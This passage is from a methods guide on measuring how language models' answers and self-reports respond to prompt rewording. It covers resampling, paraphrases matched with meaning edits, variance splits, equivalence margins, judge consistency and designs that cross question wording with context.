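The confidence interval should therefore be about twice as wide. Li and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole families. A program draws 34 families at random, allowing repeats, keeps all the prompts and answers in each, and recalculates the effect of rewording. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives the interval. The same method works when a test includes several paraphrases of one question or several questions about one passage.

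### Adding a change of meaning

Each paraphrase should be paired with an edit that changes the meaning, because a model that gave the same answer to every prompt would pass a test made only of paraphrases. The two edits should change about the same amount of text. For example, "Describe the conservation of dolphins" could be paraphrased as "Describe the protection of dolphins" and paired with "Describe the conservation of whales". Both edits replace one word, but only the second should change what the answer is about.

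Comparing rewordings with edits to the meaning can be hard to interpret unless the two are matched for how much they change the wording. Eliasof found that rewordings sometimes changed internal measures more than edits to the meaning did, and concluded that the comparison couldn't isolate the effect of meaning because those edits also changed the wording.

*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) used matching to re-examine claims of bias. DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time when the patient's gender was swapped in 919 medical questions, and 14.1% of the time when one sentence was reworded. The gender swap therefore had little or no effect beyond that of an ordinary edit.

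For their main tests, they count the share of tokens that the targeted edit changes. A model then paraphrases the original prompt until the share it changes is within half a percentage point, or as close as it can get in 50 attempts. Repeated attempts do less harm here than with a judge of meaning, because counting tokens leaves little room for error. For each prompt $p_i$, they compare the effect of the targeted edit $p_i'$ with that of the paraphrase $p_i''$:

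$$\Delta_i = d(p_i, p_i') - d(p_i, p_i'')$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the model's answer probabilities for two prompts. Comparing probabilities can reveal changes that leave the final answer the same, such as a fall from 0.95 to 0.85 in the probability of "yes". If the average $\Delta_i$ is clearly above zero, the targeted edit has an effect that rewording alone doesn't explain.

An earlier study had found models sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. When this method was applied to that study, only 5 of 120 tests were significant, and about 6 would be expected by chance at the usual 5% threshold. The method did find a clear gender bias in a different task, guessing people's occupations from their biographies, so it can detect real effects.

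Li and colleagues used a similar control in an experiment on earlier turns of a conversation. The model, dots3-note-prev, had already stated that the object was in more danger than the living subject. When the researchers replaced that conclusion with neutral text of the same length, the model chose to save the object 15.6 percentage points less often. Paraphrasing the conclusion also lowered the rate by 5.7 points, so only the remaining 9.9 points can be attributed to removing the meaning.

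An average absolute difference has two problems as a measure of sensitivity. As the results for confidence scores showed, it shrinks when all the scores fall in a narrower range, and it grows even when scores change in the wrong direction. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) avoids both problems. It tests models that score how well a caption fits an image, and measures the share of cases in which the correct caption scores higher than one with the wrong object, colour or number. Random scores would give 0.5. A researcher could similarly measure how often a model is more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one.

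### Separating noise from the effect of the prompt

Researchers should also run every version of the prompt several times, including the original. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time under one wording and 50% of the time under another. If each wording gets one run, the variation within the question has three possible sources that look alike: a real effect of wording, luck in the first run and luck in the second. With many runs, they separate:

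$$\underbrace{0.7 \times 0.3}_{\text{total, } 0.21} = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(0.9,\, 0.5)}_{\text{wording, } 0.04} + \underbrace{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.5}{2}}_{\text{sampling noise, } 0.17}$$

Less than a fifth of this variation comes from the wording. This is why Romanou and colleagues, who used single runs, describe their estimate of the prompt's share as an upper bound.

The same rule applies to scores on a scale. For a score $Y$ and a prompt version $w$, the law of total variance gives

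$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_w\big(E[Y \mid w]\big)}_{\text{between versions}} + \underbrace{E_w\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid w)\big]}_{\text{within a version}}$$

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) uses this law to separate differences between questions from sampling noise, and points out that it also holds for the difference between two models' scores on each question. A rewording test can likewise compare the original and the paraphrase question by question. This also reveals changes that cancel out in the average, like those Faghih and colleagues found.

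For example, Tagliabue and Dung had Claude Opus 4 complete a wellbeing questionnaire 20 times in each of six conditions. Its overall average score was 194.8.

| Added text | Mean total | Squared distance from 194.8 | Variance between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 177.65 | 295.0 | 22.8 |
| Code block | 204.00 | 84.2 | 19.9 |
| Mathematical symbols | 194.10 | 0.5 | 14.6 |
| Flower emojis | 199.05 | 17.9 | 12.0 |
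| Dialogue | 198.70 | 15.0 | 21.9 |
| Dislike of cats | 195.45 | 0.4 | 17.8 |

The squared distances add up to 413. Dividing by five, one less than the number of conditions, gives a variance of 82.6 for the condition means. The average variance between runs is 18.2. Because each mean still contains a little noise from its 20 runs, the variance due to the condition is slightly less than 82.6:

$$82.6 - \frac{18.2}{20} = 81.7 \qquad\qquad \frac{81.7}{81.7 + 18.2} \approx 0.82$$

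About 82% of the variance of a single score therefore comes from the condition and 18% from sampling. The 82% is uncertain because there are only six conditions, and it depends heavily on the plain prompt. Without that prompt, the condition's share falls to about 45%.

The 82% doesn't measure sensitivity to wording, because the conditions aren't pure paraphrases. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) says that a test of sensitivity to wording should keep the task, content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method the same across prompt variants.

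The split also shows that extra runs help more when they are spread over different prompts. The average of 20 runs of a single prompt has a standard deviation of 9.1 points around the mean for all prompts of this kind, because repetition doesn't remove the effect of the chosen prompt. Running 20 different prompts once each would reduce that to 2.2 points. But estimating the noise takes at least two runs per prompt, so a sensible design uses many wordings with a few runs each.

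Single runs can mislead because totals vary even when the prompt stays the same. With Opus 4's noise, two totals from the same prompt would differ by more than 12 points about 5% of the time. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), noise made up anywhere from 11% to 34% of the variance when models had to think of uses for a plastic bottle.

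### Showing that a difference is small

A test with too few runs can miss a real difference between two wordings, so a non-significant result isn't evidence that they have the same effect. With three runs per wording, almost no difference would be significant.

An equivalence test requires evidence that two wordings give similar results. The researcher chooses a margin $\delta$ in advance and tests whether the data rule out a difference of $\delta$ or more in either direction. At the 5% level, the test passes if the whole 90% confidence interval lies between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. The interval is 90% because the test allows a 5% error on each side.

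For the wellbeing questionnaire, the published means and standard deviations give the following intervals for the three non-significant comparisons and one significant comparison. Differences are relative to the plain prompt.

| Comparison | Difference | 90% interval | Within 5 points? | Within 10 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 3, code block | 4.47 | 0.1 to 8.8 | No | Yes |
| Sonnet 3.7, code block | 2.55 | −0.6 to 5.7 | No | Yes |
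| Sonnet 4, mathematical symbols | 1.85 | −0.5 to 4.2 | Yes | Yes |
| Sonnet 4, flower emojis (significant) | 4.65 | 2.3 to 7.0 | No | Yes |

With a margin of 5 points, only one of the three non-significant pairs passes. With a margin of 10, all three pass, and so does the pair with a significant difference, because a difference can be real but too small to matter.

Since the result depends on the margin, researchers should choose the margin based on the purpose of the test, not the data. For example, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 are about 7 points apart with the plain prompt, so a researcher who wants to rank them would need a margin well below 7, because a larger wording effect could reverse their order.

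The margin also determines how many runs the test needs. If two prompts have the same true mean and the variance between runs is $\sigma^2$, a test with a 90% chance of passing needs about

$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2 (1.645 + 1.645)^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs of each prompt. With Opus 4's variance of 18.2, that is about 16 runs for a margin of 5 points and 99 for a margin of 2.

Li and colleagues' results need the same caution. Rewording changed how often each model chose the living subject by −3.0 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro (95% interval −6.3 to 0.3), 2.1 for GLM 5.3 Flash (−4.8 to 9.1), −1.1 for Kimi K3 (−5.6 to 3.8) and −5.6 for Jev 1.13 (−22.3 to 9.8). All four intervals include zero, so the researchers are right that they detected no reliable shift. They also say that the result supports robustness to these rewrites. That is reasonable for the first three models if a change of 10 points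 would be unimportant, but they set no margin in advance. Jev's interval is too wide to support that claim. Even for DeepSeek, a fall of 6.3 points, the lower end of its interval, would be large relative to its original rate of 14.7%.

### Scoring the answers

Researchers should score answers by what they mean, as the comparison of rigid scoring with model judges showed. In ProtectionBench, judges label only which action the model commits to first, and they don't know which model wrote the answer. In a rewording test, judges also shouldn't know which version of the prompt an answer came from.

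The same judges should score every version. Li and colleagues reused their original answers, which Mistral and Gemma models had labelled with help from other judges. GPT-5.6 Terra labelled the answers to the paraphrases. A difference between judges could look like an effect of wording or hide one. The change of judges probably mattered little here, since the original judges agreed on 99.3% of the answers from the commercial services, and Jev's choices needed no judge. It would have been riskier for the Qwen models, where the original judges agreed on only 84.1%.

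A choice between clear categories is usually better than a rating. In Yagubyan's experiment with judges that rated answers, 44.7% of the variance in the ratings was noise from the judges, so a difference between 8 and 9 meant little.

Questionnaires also need reverse-worded items. Suppose an added instruction makes a model agree with every statement by one point more. The total on a 42-item questionnaire would change by 42 points if no items were reversed, but would stay the same if half were. Half the items in the wellbeing questionnaire are reversed, so Opus 4's 26-point rise with the code block can't come from a uniform tendency to agree more.

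Reporting the two halves separately makes the cause easier to see. After reverse-scoring, a stronger tendency to agree moves the two scores in opposite directions, while a more favourable self-description raises both. A reversed item can also serve as a change of meaning, though not as a paraphrase. A model that agrees equally with "My life has a purpose" and "My life has no purpose" isn't responding to what the statements mean.

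### The question and its context

A prompt for a self-report has a question and a context, such as an earlier task, a story or a formatting instruction. If researchers change both at once, they can't tell which one changed the report. It's better to test every wording of the question with every context.

Suppose a model's wellbeing score without a story is 180 under one wording and 182 under another, but after a story the scores are 200 and 230. Testing the wordings only without the story would suggest that wording hardly matters. Testing the story with only the first wording would suggest that the story raises the score by 20 points, but it raises the score by 48 under the second wording.

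When a test changes the context, each version should add the same amount of text. Li and colleagues did this by stopping models partway through their reasoning, inserting one of three sentences of equal token length, and letting them continue. Qwen3.5 27B chose the living subject 57.3% of the time after a neutral sentence, 52.2% after a reminder of the physical risks, and 85.7% after a sentence that gave living beings priority over property. Because the neutral sentence was just as long, the 28-point rise must come from the content of the priority sentence.

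### Matching the design to the claim

| Design | What it can show |
|---|---|
| The same prompt, repeated | How much answers vary when the prompt doesn't change |
| Checked paraphrases, with repeated runs | Whether these rewordings change the answers beyond sampling noise |
| The same, with an equivalence test and a margin set in advance | That the effect of these rewordings is too small to matter |
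| Paraphrases and changes of meaning, matched for size | Whether answers respond more to meaning than to wording |
| One question in several contexts | Whether a self-report depends on context, but not whether it depends on the question's wording |
| Several wordings of the question in several contexts | Whether wording, context or a combination of them changes the report |
| The same text with altered activations | Whether a report depends on the model's internal state |
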